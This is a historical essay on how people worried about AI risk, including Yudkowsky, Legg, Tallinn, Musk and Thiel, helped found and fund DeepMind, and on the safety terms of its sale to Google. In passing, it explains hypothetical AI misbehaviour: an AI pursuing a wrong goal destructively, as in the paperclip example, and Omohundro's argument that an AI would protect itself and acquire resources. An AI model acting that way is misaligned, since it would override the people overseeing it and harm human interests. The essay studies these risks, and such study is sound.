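# How people worried about AI risk helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

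## The people who worried about AI before the labs existed, and the charge against them

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, writers, donors and institutes that aims to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It formed between about 2000 and 2010, when few computer scientists took the subject seriously. Its members argued about two kinds of system that nobody yet knew how to build: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human in almost every field.

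Three companies later set out to build such systems, and all three reached the frontier, meaning they were among the companies making the most capable AI systems of their time. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015 and released ChatGPT in 2022. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021. People from the safety community, or people it had persuaded, helped found, finance or staff each company. For years the community has therefore faced the charge that it sped up a dangerous technology while trying to prevent it.

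### The Singularity Institute

The community's oldest organisation began with the wish to build AI faster. On 1 January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer aged twenty, published *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He announced it on the mailing list of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing and the limits of the human mind. He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than ours. He thought that the technology most likely to wipe out humanity was nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He saw AI as the remedy, so he thought it had to be built before nanotechnology, by 2010 and preferably by 2005.

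His method was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next. Since no single team could afford the work, the plan called for a free, open-source core and an industry around it, with cheaper software development as the selling point. A non-profit institute would collect donations, he hoped from Silicon Valley millionaires, and pay for the prototype. He wanted supporters to be ready to oppose any regulation of AI, and to evade it if it came. Founders of AI companies would later use the same argument, that the right people should build a powerful technology first because something worse is coming. In 2000 he was worried about nanotechnology, while later founders have usually pointed to a careless rival.

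Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The organisation, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. But according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax filings for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals are good for people. In 2001 he published a long treatment of how to make an AI Friendly, and that summer the institute began work on Flare, a programming language meant to help build a superhuman AI. It pursued both safety and faster progress for about two years, until it dropped Flare in 2003.

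Yudkowsky dates the break to late 2002. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, his essay of September 2008, concludes that his earlier designs, to the extent they made sense at all, would have killed everyone. He had known since 2001 that an AI might have the wrong goals, but he had not really believed that the project could fail. He now thought that he should not proceed until he knew it was safe, and he rejected the usual objection that if a careful project delays, careless ones "will beat you to the punch". He wrote that AGI researchers find it easy to imagine a rival succeeding and hard to imagine making a fatal mistake themselves, and that being the best available project is no protection if the best is still not good enough. This is his own account, written six years later to teach a lesson, but the documents of 2000 and 2001 support its outline. The name of Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind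 two years after the essay, appears in the comments under it.

The institute still wanted to build AGI after it turned towards safety. Its stated mission from 2007 was to develop a safe AGI that could modify itself, and in 2008 it gave a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project under its own director of research, Ben Goertzel. It later lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the community's debates, argues in the comments on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026) that around 2013 the institute still planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team, and that he can find no clear retraction until much later. Richard Ngo, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote the retrospective, doubts that the plan survived until 2016. He adds that it would have failed gracefully anyway, because its first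 step was to solve the theory before anyone spent heavily on computing. It seems more important here that the institute never trained a system that mattered, whatever it intended. Today MIRI wants all development of AI to stop until somebody has solved the safety problem.

### Oxford, LessWrong and the arrival of effective altruism

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and gave the same concerns an academic home. He and Yudkowsky came from the same circles. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* describes the safety work of 2000 to 2012 as closely tied to techno-utopian thought and especially to transhumanism, the movement that wants to improve human beings through technology. So most of the people who first worried about superintelligence were enthusiasts for technology who badly wanted advanced AI but saw a problem with it, and few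 of them wished it never to arrive.

In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started a blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's essays for it grew into LessWrong, the forum he opened in February 2009, whose users came to call themselves rationalists. LessWrong dealt mostly with errors of reasoning, but the institute also valued it as a place to recruit, and many of the institute's visiting fellows had discovered it through the forum.

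Technology investors gave small amounts of money. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations to the institute up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and then joined its board of advisers. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched donations up to $125,000 at the end of 2010. From 2006 the institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, whose 2010 meeting played a part in DeepMind's history. Even in 2015, the institutes in Berkeley and Oxford each spent only about $1 million.

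Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, took up AI risk later and with doubts. In the spring of 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, exchanged letters with Tallinn about the Singularity Institute. Dario Amodei, who would lead Anthropic a decade later, was on the phone call that opened the exchange. Karnofsky (2012) then explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors, and the institute's director conceded many of his complaints. The movement became more supportive of work on AI risk from 2013. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made AI risk a focus in 2016, and by July 2022 it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

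### Why they expected superintelligence to be dangerous

The fear rests on two ideas. One is the intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

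The other idea is that an AI could do harm by pursuing the wrong goal. In a 2003 paper Bostrom imagined an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips. It does not hate anyone or misread its instructions, but it keeps turning matter into paperclips, including the matter that people need to live. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) says that a very capable system might understand perfectly well what humans want and still pursue, with great intensity, the slightly wrong goal its programmers gave it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference.

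GiveWell added that humans dominate other species through what may be a fairly small advantage in intelligence, and that those species now depend on human decisions. It also said that a system that learns quickly may leave no time for trial and error, and that machine learning had made far more progress in teaching programs facts than in giving them appropriate values.

The same review listed what are still the main reasons for doubt. Nobody knew when such systems would come. The danger seemed to require a system that acts on its own across many domains, and narrower tools might change the world first. Progress might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of a good club player to beating everyone. GiveWell still judged the risk plausible and, with stakes so high, thought that was reason enough to prepare.

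Anyone who accepts this argument also accepts that AGI is possible and that it would be the most powerful technology in history. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of a "first-mover effect", in which the fate of the Earth depends on the nature of the first mind to cross some threshold of intelligence. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, from the same year, concludes that one should stop until one knows more. But a reader could as easily conclude that a responsible person must build AGI first, and several readers came to that view.

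### Who counts as a member

Accounts of the community's role in the labs often differ because writers mean different people by "the community," so it helps to separate three degrees of membership.

The core members were Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Tallinn and Paul Christiano, who worked or donated mainly to prevent AI catastrophe. Christiano was a researcher active on LessWrong from 2010 who later worked at OpenAI. The persuaded outsiders already had careers and fortunes when they began to worry about AI. They include Elon Musk, who had given $10 million for safety research by 2015, and Sam Altman, the investor who became OpenAI's chief executive. The worried builders were Legg, his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, and Amodei, who wanted to make AGI but also thought it dangerous. These groups aren't sharply separated. Amodei was on Karnofsky's call in 2011 and was a scientific adviser to Open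 Philanthropy by 2015, yet Ngo describes him as still new to the field at about that time.

If the worried group is defined most narrowly, no core member founded any of the three companies, leaving their money, introductions, ideas and labour to examine. If the group includes AI builders who were worried themselves, the charge becomes nearly true by definition for DeepMind and Anthropic, whose founders plainly shared the worry. But it then explains much less, since someone like Legg might have wanted to build AGI, and feared it, even if the Singularity Institute had never existed. The outsiders who were persuaded are the best test of influence, because one can compare what they believed before and after they met the argument. Critics also trust these outsiders' concern for safety the least.

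### The charge in four parts

*Acceleration* means bringing about a given level of AI capability earlier than it would otherwise have come. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without a given person, grant or company. Suppose a donor funds a laboratory that produces the first program able to pass a medical exam, in January 2020. If a rival would have produced one in January 2021 without the gift, the donor accelerated AI by a year, but if the rival was two weeks behind, the donor accelerated it by only two weeks. The acceleration is harder to estimate if the rival entered the field only because the donor's laboratory had frightened or inspired it.

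Safety-minded developers often defend their work by saying that if they stopped, someone else would build the same thing. *A frontier AI company should shut down* objects that this treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, when a large company that closed and cited the danger might move governments and rivals to act. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, warns that people can always imagine an alternative history in which their own work did good, which makes counterfactuals a ready source of excuses. Accusers can also imagine a history that supports their charge.

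With these terms the charge divides into four claims:

- People who feared a catastrophe from AI took part in founding, funding or staffing the three labs.
- Without them the labs would not have arisen, or not so soon.
- The labs moved the frontier forward, beyond what others were about to do anyway.
- Concern about safety, rather than money or ambition, was the motive.

Hardly anyone disputes that people worried about AI risk took part in founding the labs. The best-known claim that the labs depended on them comes from an insider, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong. In January 2023, when he and his colleague Ben Pace decided to close an office they had opened for safety researchers in Berkeley, he explained his doubts in messages that they later published. According to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* (Habryka and Pace, 2023), he thought the community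 had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of all three labs and had probably had a large effect on the pace of AI. He would have preferred a world without any of the labs, though he called himself quite uncertain.

Critics outside the community are less tentative. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) says that those who warn of extinction are doing their best to speed up the industry. Tyler Cowen, an economist who welcomes the labs, quoted Habryka's message in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) and called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists of all. He meant this partly as a compliment. All four claims could be true and the acceleration still be welcome. Ngo presses the charge hard, but he also declines to say that faster AI has been bad for the world. He objects that people who bring about the opposite of their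 stated aim should not hold great power.

Some people claim more confidently than the evidence supports that progress towards AGI depended on those who worried about it. Habryka noticed that people worried about AGI had produced a very large share of that progress, and inferred that the worry itself had made a difference. He thought a rival explanation somewhat less likely, that the community attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas and who might have done well in AI anyway. There was also serious AI research elsewhere. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026) points out, in a reply to Ngo, that Yann LeCun co-founded Facebook's AI laboratory and never accepted the community's case.

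It is easier to judge whether the labs moved the frontier, because models have release dates and can be compared with rivals' models. Ngo's case relies on particular projects, above all safety researchers' work on OpenAI's language models.

Motive is the hardest of the four to establish. A contributor to *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* argued, early in the chatbot boom, that "believers" were still driving the push towards AGI more than money or rivalry between states, and saw a decent chance that the vision would fade if the three labs closed. Ngo is less sure that belief explains so much. He suspects that many people wanted to do something that felt important, and that the important work tended to bring money, prestige and closeness to power. Someone can sincerely fear AI and also find that fear a convenient justification. Yudkowsky admitted this of himself, writing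 that he had not stopped in 2001 mostly because he could not bear to be someone who was not ready to start coding.

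## The Singularity Summit of 2010 and the founding of DeepMind

DeepMind was the first of the three companies, and its ties to the Singularity Institute came mainly through Shane Legg, one of its founders. Legg is a New Zealander who trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American companies specialising in AI, according to dw2's *Machine super intelligence* (2009), the announcement of a lecture he gave in London. One of his employers was Ben Goertzel, who later became the institute's director of research. Legg has said that a talk Yudkowsky gave at Goertzel's company in 2000 made him take superintelligence seriously.

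That talk came two years before Yudkowsky decided that his own designs would have killed everyone. In 2000 he was still urging his supporters to build AI as fast as they could, so Legg did not simply hear a warning and take it as an invitation.

### What Legg believed

Legg returned to university in 2003, and in June 2008 he defended his doctoral thesis in Switzerland. The notice of the defence, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), describes its subject as AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent devised by his adviser, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe and treats shorter programs as more likely. It rules out the environments that contradict what it has observed, then picks the action that promises the most reward on average across the rest. No real machine could run it, because there are infinitely many programs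 to consider. But Legg and Hutter used the same idea to define intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect there. The sum runs over all the environments and gives simple ones the most weight, so an agent scores highly if it does well in many of them. The reward need not be something people want, so a machine could score extremely well and still be dangerous, as Bostrom's paperclip example illustrates. *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008) later discussed the broader implications of superintelligence. Legg won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute when he finished his doctorate.

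Legg was interested in the institute's subject but doubted its strategy. The LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes his blog from the year before he co-founded DeepMind. He had the impression that the institute thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could produce something safe. Legg called this betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", and expected it to fail. He wanted "a kind of AGI VC company", a parent organisation that would back several promising teams, as a venture capital firm does, and drop those that made no progress.

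He also thought there was little time. At the end of 2009, in a blog post called *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his estimates, with a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He expected supercomputers to be fast enough by the 2020s that the remaining problem would be finding the right algorithms, and he looked to the brain for those. The brain learns partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and adjusts to the rewards it gets, and neuroscientists told him they would understand that process within ten years. The cortex was much harder to explain, but he guessed that advances in neural networks would produce something able to do its job before anyone understood how the cortex worked.

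Carl Shulman, another member of the community, objected in the comments that Legg could not be so confident without explaining why other experts disagreed. He said Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, disagreed very strongly. Legg, who was about to start an AGI company, replied, "Let's hope that he's right." But Legg didn't change his mind, because he thought cognitive science was too speculative to help much with building AGI.

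In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg gave LessWrong an interview that TIME cites for his estimate of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said it depended on the period. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought that if a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of us, it would probably do so efficiently.

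Legg called his reason for building AGI anyway "a chicken and egg issue". Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he didn't see how anyone could make it safe in advance. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but expected an abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. One can object that understanding a range of possible designs doesn't require building the most capable one. Legg's argument is stronger if useful safety research requires working systems, but much weaker if those systems can be far from dangerous. He also thought there was too little awareness of AI risk, but feared that publicity could backfire, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

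### The lecture and the partnership

On 31 October 2009, Legg lectured to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London, at a meeting of a British transhumanist group. Wood (2009) reported the talk two days later in the blog post *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg described a scaled-down version of AIXI that could already learn noughts and crosses, simple mazes and Pac-Man without being given good strategies. His last slide presented what he called the Halloween scenario.

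The scenario assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a thousand trillion operations a second, and that researchers would have strong algorithms for neural networks and a fairly good understanding of reinforcement learning in the brain. Many groups would then be working on AGI modelled on the brain. Some would show promising results and get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop machine. There would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI". Wood concluded that superintelligence might then arrive suddenly, with unpredictable results. He considered two responses. Researchers could move into work on Friendly AI, but he thought it would be very hard to shift a field spread across so many countries. Or people could look for reasons to think that AGI would take longer, which he thought reckless. Legg soon started a company, a response Wood had not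 considered.

Sebastian Mallaby, author of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind and biography of its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, treats a 2009 lecture by Legg as the company's origin. He told Tim Ferriss, in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that Legg smiled as he described machines beyond human control. When someone in the audience asked for a remedy, Legg replied, "How do we stop it?" and giggled. Mallaby thinks people laugh at annihilation because it is absurd. The lecture shows that the danger was part of Legg's case for AGI from the beginning, rather than something the company added later to please investors or regulators.

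Mallaby says that a video of the lecture is online, which fits the Birkbeck talk, since Wood also mentions videos of it. But Legg wrote at the end of 2009 that he had recently given a talk on the singularity at the Gatsby Unit, the neuroscience centre at University College London where he and Hassabis both worked. So it is not certain which talk brought them together.

Hassabis came to AGI by another route. He had been a chess prodigy and had run a video game studio before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. According to Mallaby, he had wanted to build powerful AI since he was seventeen, and would have done it at a university if he could. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But he shared its assumption that AI would be safest if a single project built it. He imagined elite scientists working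 on it together in a secluded research centre.

According to *Book Review*, a post on the blog millicosm, Legg was Hassabis's link to the people around Yudkowsky, and the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was more interested in practical problems such as the pagers that nurses used. So only Legg clearly belonged to the Singularity Institute's circle. Hassabis took the risk seriously, but he had wanted to build AGI before he met Legg.

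### Thiel's party

Most investors turned the founders down. Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026) quotes Hassabis as later saying that "finding initial funding for this was very hard." The investor who writes that blog thinks the refusals were reasonable because DeepMind had no product or revenue. Mallaby adds that AI in 2010 could not recognise a photograph of a cat. The closest Hassabis had come to a real investor before Thiel was David Gammon, a financier who saw a religious side to the project and spoke of finding God's algorithm. Scientists were also wary of AGI. Legg wrote at the end of 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers for fear that colleagues would think them cranks.

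Thiel, the Singularity Institute's best-known donor, had helped to start the Singularity Summit. The 2010 summit took place in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August, according to the institute's call for volunteers, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010). Hassabis and Legg both spoke there.

The institute gave a platform to people who were trying to build AGI. Goertzel, who was trying to build it himself, wrote on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben, that autumn that the institute had consistently welcomed speakers who disagreed strongly with it. His post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), disputed what he called the "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He could not find a careful argument for the idea anywhere, so he put one together. Its first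 two premises are that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, and that human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them could soon turn into something hostile. The other two are that an AI past a certain level could improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it, and that it would then probably disregard our right to exist.

Goertzel found the point about random minds fairly plausible but doubted the rest. Human values had changed many times and seemed robust to him, and he expected the path to a runaway AI to be gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove a real AGI safe, because he thought nobody could define "safety" precisely enough for a proof. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity and, much like Legg, wanted to learn about the danger by building and studying early systems. People at the Summit who broadly agreed that AGI might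 be catastrophic disagreed about whether to build it.

After the conference, Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the bishop and the knight. Players value the two pieces equally, but the pieces move quite differently, and Hassabis told Thiel that the best players understood the strengths of each. Thiel agreed to see him the next day with Legg and Suleyman, and went on to invest about $2.25 million. This account comes from a December 2023 New York Times article, as reported in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023). Thiel's investment was the first significant one in DeepMind, and one of his first outside Silicon Valley.

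### Where the accounts differ

In Business Insider's version, Hassabis gets Thiel's attention by himself, and Yudkowsky doesn't appear. In Mallaby's, as millicosm summarises it, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also says that the institute introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at a conference it had organised. The book lists this among effects that the two now regard with "ambivalence or regret", according to the *Book Review* that quotes the passage. Neither man has an obvious reason to invent something he regrets. The versions are also compatible, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction and left Hassabis to persuade Thiel.

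These accounts are less independent than they look. Cade Metz, who had written about DeepMind in *Genius Makers* (2021), was one of the reporters on the Times article, so the book and the article don't count as two separate sources. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. He also interviewed Thiel, but Hassabis is probably the main source for much of what Mallaby writes about the early days.

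The accounts disagree more over who at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, wanted the deal. In a 2017 talk, Hassabis said that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting". Mallaby mainly credits Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm who had championed its investment in SpaceX and was looking for another Elon Musk. In his account, Thiel was interested but kept his distance, and Hassabis's refusal to leave London put off both Thiel and the other partners. Nosek insisted on the deal and promised to fly to London for board meetings.

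Both stories are possible under the firm's rules. Thiel disliked deciding on investments by vote, because he thought voting produced a portfolio of companies that nobody objected to. He let partners follow their own convictions, so one enthusiastic partner could push through a deal that the others doubted. Even Hassabis recalled that Thiel took some persuading that London made sense. Most likely, Thiel liked Hassabis at once and Nosek then got the investment made.

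Mallaby says the investment was $2 million for half the company, while the Times reported about $2.25 million. Hassabis told the Times that he had been "preparing for that meeting for a year", but if Legg's lecture of October 2009 began the partnership, they had less than ten months before the Summit. In that case, either Hassabis rounded up or he was already thinking of approaching Thiel before he and Legg had agreed to start anything.

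### What the introduction was worth

If Hassabis did spend months preparing for one investor, the introduction probably mattered a good deal, because it gave him the meeting he most wanted. The founders knew that few people with money were willing to fund AGI research in 2010. They also sold half of their company for about $2 million, which they would hardly have done with a competing offer.

Hassabis's preparation also suggests that he would probably have found another way to meet Thiel, since he had learned Thiel's tastes and planned a conversation about bishops and knights well ahead. He and Legg were on the programme of a conference that Thiel had helped to start, and they might have met him at the party without Yudkowsky's help. Hassabis had wanted to build AGI since he was a teenager, and Gammon, though unusual, had come close to investing. The sum was also small for a technology company.

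Without Thiel, DeepMind seems unlikely to have waited more than two years for funding, provided that its founders kept trying and stayed together. Money for AI became much easier to find about two years after the Summit. In 2012 a program called AlexNet did so well at recognising images that companies began competing to hire AI researchers. By the end of that year Thiel no longer wanted to put more money into DeepMind, because he found the company too expensive and AI too mainstream.

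But a DeepMind founded in 2012 would have had to compete with much richer firms for the same few researchers, without a team that had already spent two years learning to combine neural networks with reinforcement learning. That team showed a program playing Atari games in December 2013, a few weeks before Google bought the company. The introduction probably gave DeepMind a head start, though somebody might have founded a similar laboratory without it.

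Legg's own conversion may matter more, because without him Hassabis would have had no obvious way into the Summit or to Yudkowsky. It is also harder to assess, because Legg might well have come to the idea without Yudkowsky's talk. He was already working for Goertzel, who wanted to build AGI and talked about it constantly.

Thiel doesn't seem to have invested out of concern about AI risk. He told Mallaby that people like Hassabis have one company in them, and that Hassabis's was the one that would build AGI. He also liked the investment because it was contrarian. He had earlier supported the Singularity Institute, then put a larger sum into DeepMind, whose chief scientist thought the institute's plan would almost certainly fail. Thiel may simply have wanted to support unusual people who thought AI would matter. Safety-minded investors such as Jaan Tallinn came in only in later rounds, as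 Tallinn points out in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

Yudkowsky's part in this was strange, because he had argued since 2008 that nobody should go ahead with AGI before knowing that it was safe. Goertzel observed in October 2010 that anyone who fully accepted the institute's view ought not to work on practical AGI projects or even publish theory about how to build AGI, and that the institute's own researchers were doing no practical AGI work for that reason. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky should not have introduced Hassabis and Legg, who wanted to build AGI, to Thiel, who could fund it.

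## DeepMind's safety-minded investors and the terms of its sale to Google

Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk bought shares in DeepMind after Thiel did. Both say they invested because they feared what companies like it might build.

Tallinn doubted the danger until March 2009, when he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco's airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). His fund joined DeepMind's second and third investment rounds and came to own about 1% of the company. He told Semafor that he wants "to displace money that doesn't care", so that shares in AI companies go to people who worry about the technology. *Pausing the AI Revolution*, a podcast interview with him on The Cognitive Revolution, mentions another aim, which is to have a say in organisations that he thinks might take too much risk. He had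 a say at DeepMind as a member of its board.

Musk met Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and invited him to the SpaceX factory. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk explained in the canteen that a colony on Mars could preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid ruined the Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. Soon afterwards he invested $5 million in the company so that he could monitor it. In the New York Times version, retold by Gizmodo, Hassabis wanted Musk's money and pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow the colonists to Mars and destroy them. By 2014 Musk was making the argument himself, telling CNBC that AI would "chase us there pretty quickly".

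In the same interview, reported in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*, Musk said he had not invested for a return and liked to "keep an eye on what's going on". He gave the same reason in 2017, according to AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017). These statements all date from after the sale, so they may make his motive seem simpler than it was. But nobody disputes that Hassabis raised money from Musk partly by telling him that AI might wipe out humanity.

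### What a small stake could do

Whether Tallinn's money displaced other investors' money depends on how many other people wanted the shares. Suppose a company wants to raise £10 million and has offers of £15 million. If an investor worried about AI risk supplies £1 million, that keeps out £1 million from someone else, and the company grows no faster. If the company has offers of only £9 million, the same £1 million gives it more to spend. DeepMind may have been in either position. By late 2012 Thiel thought it too expensive, which suggests that others were willing to pay the price, but Mallaby also describes funding problems that grew until the founders sold.

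Tallinn could not outvote anyone with 1% of the shares. His seat on the board mattered more, since a director hears the company's plans and votes on them. But British law requires directors to promote the success of the company for its shareholders, so he couldn't simply act for humanity. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, gives the fullest account of the safety terms. Based on conversations with 25 people, it credits the founders with the terms and does not mention Tallinn, though he may have argued for them in private. In 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed", referring to his whole strategy of investing in AI companies. He said the companies' leaders were privately concerned but publicly avoided any step that would deal with the problem.

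Musk had bought shares in DeepMind to know what it was doing, but they did not keep him well informed about its sale. According to Hodson, Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. Isaacson writes that Musk heard about the plan only at the end of that year.

Musk may also have helped to start those talks. A few weeks after Hassabis's visit, he described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, and Mallaby suggests that Musk's boasting about the investment may have prompted Google's interest. At Musk's birthday party in 2013, the two men argued about whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Page thought it would be the next stage of evolution and accused Musk of favouring his own species. This gave Musk a particular reason not to want Page to own DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, who had brought Thiel's firm into the company, tried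 to raise the money for a rival offer. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in a closet on Skype trying to persuade Hassabis not to sell to Google, but he went ahead with the sale.

### Why Hassabis sold

Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Hodson gives the price as $600 million. *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, published by Greylock, the venture capital firm Suleyman later joined, puts it at $650 million. *Leadership & Staff*, a page on LittleSis, a database of powerful people, gives it only as more than $400 million. The difference may come partly from confusing pounds with dollars, since £400 million was worth about $660 million at the time. Tallinn's 1% would have sold for roughly $4 million to $6.5 million.

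Accounts differ on whether DeepMind had to sell. Hodson says it had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. Mallaby says money was getting tight and Hassabis disliked having to raise it. Both could be right if DeepMind had enough money to carry on but not to buy the computing power its founders expected to need. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned Facebook down because he thought its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk's offer looked doubtful without Thiel's backing. Google could promise enough computing power, and Page had wanted to build AI since the start of his career.

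DeepMind's founders also obtained two kinds of safety terms, one of which was a ban on military use. Neither company has published the contract, and accounts of the ban's wording differ. Hassabis has said that no DeepMind technology was to serve "military or intelligence purposes", while Time reports a promise covering military or surveillance purposes.

The other term concerned control of DeepMind's technology. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that before the sale the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior barristers in London. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if the company ever created it. The source said the board gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep its most dangerous technology out of Google's sole control. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would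 not answer detailed questions, but it told Hodson that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". If Hodson's source was right, these were unusually strong terms for a company to win from its buyer, but they had a gap, because somebody would first have to decide that DeepMind had built AGI.

### The board that met once

Page also agreed to create what Isaacson calls a "safety council", with Musk as a member. The council was probably part of the same promise, although Hodson describes a legal body whose members were secret, while Isaacson describes a meeting of famous technologists. It met once, at SpaceX in August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale. Page, Hassabis, Google chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended.

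Musk decided that the council was worthless. Isaacson says this is why Musk began holding his own dinners on AI safety and took his worries to President Obama. But Musk saw Obama in May 2015, so if the August date is correct, he had begun looking for other ways to act before the council met. By the end of the year he had helped start OpenAI, and Hoffman was among its backers.

Hassabis thought that Musk and Hoffman had betrayed him. In Mallaby's account, he had invited them in good faith, and they used what they heard about DeepMind's plans against him. If Musk was right, Google never meant the board to have any power, and if Hassabis was right, the board gave DeepMind's secrets to people who were about to compete with it. The board's membership made that likely, since Musk had tried to buy DeepMind eighteen months earlier, and few people in 2015 understood AGI, took its dangers seriously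 and had no wish to build it themselves.

### The attempt to leave Google

Hassabis and Suleyman then tried to change who controlled the company. Mallaby describes a plan for a semi-independent DeepMind whose board would have three members from DeepMind, three from Google and three outsiders. Either side would have needed the votes of two outsiders to win a simple majority. Hoffman, who had by then also backed OpenAI, pledged $1 billion.

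The money gave the founders some leverage but was far too little to replace Google. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, according to Hodson, or roughly $360 million. At that rate Hoffman's pledge would have lasted less than three years. DeepMind also depended on Google's computers, and Google owned the company outright. The founders' main strength was that their researchers were loyal to Hassabis and might follow him to a competitor. Hodson thought this gave them real power, but he also heard that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with all their money from the sale.

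Sundar Pichai, who had succeeded Page as Google's chief executive, refused the plan. Mallaby describes strain between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017, and Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* dates the end of the bid for autonomy to 2021, so the founders had probably lost the argument well before the talks formally ended.

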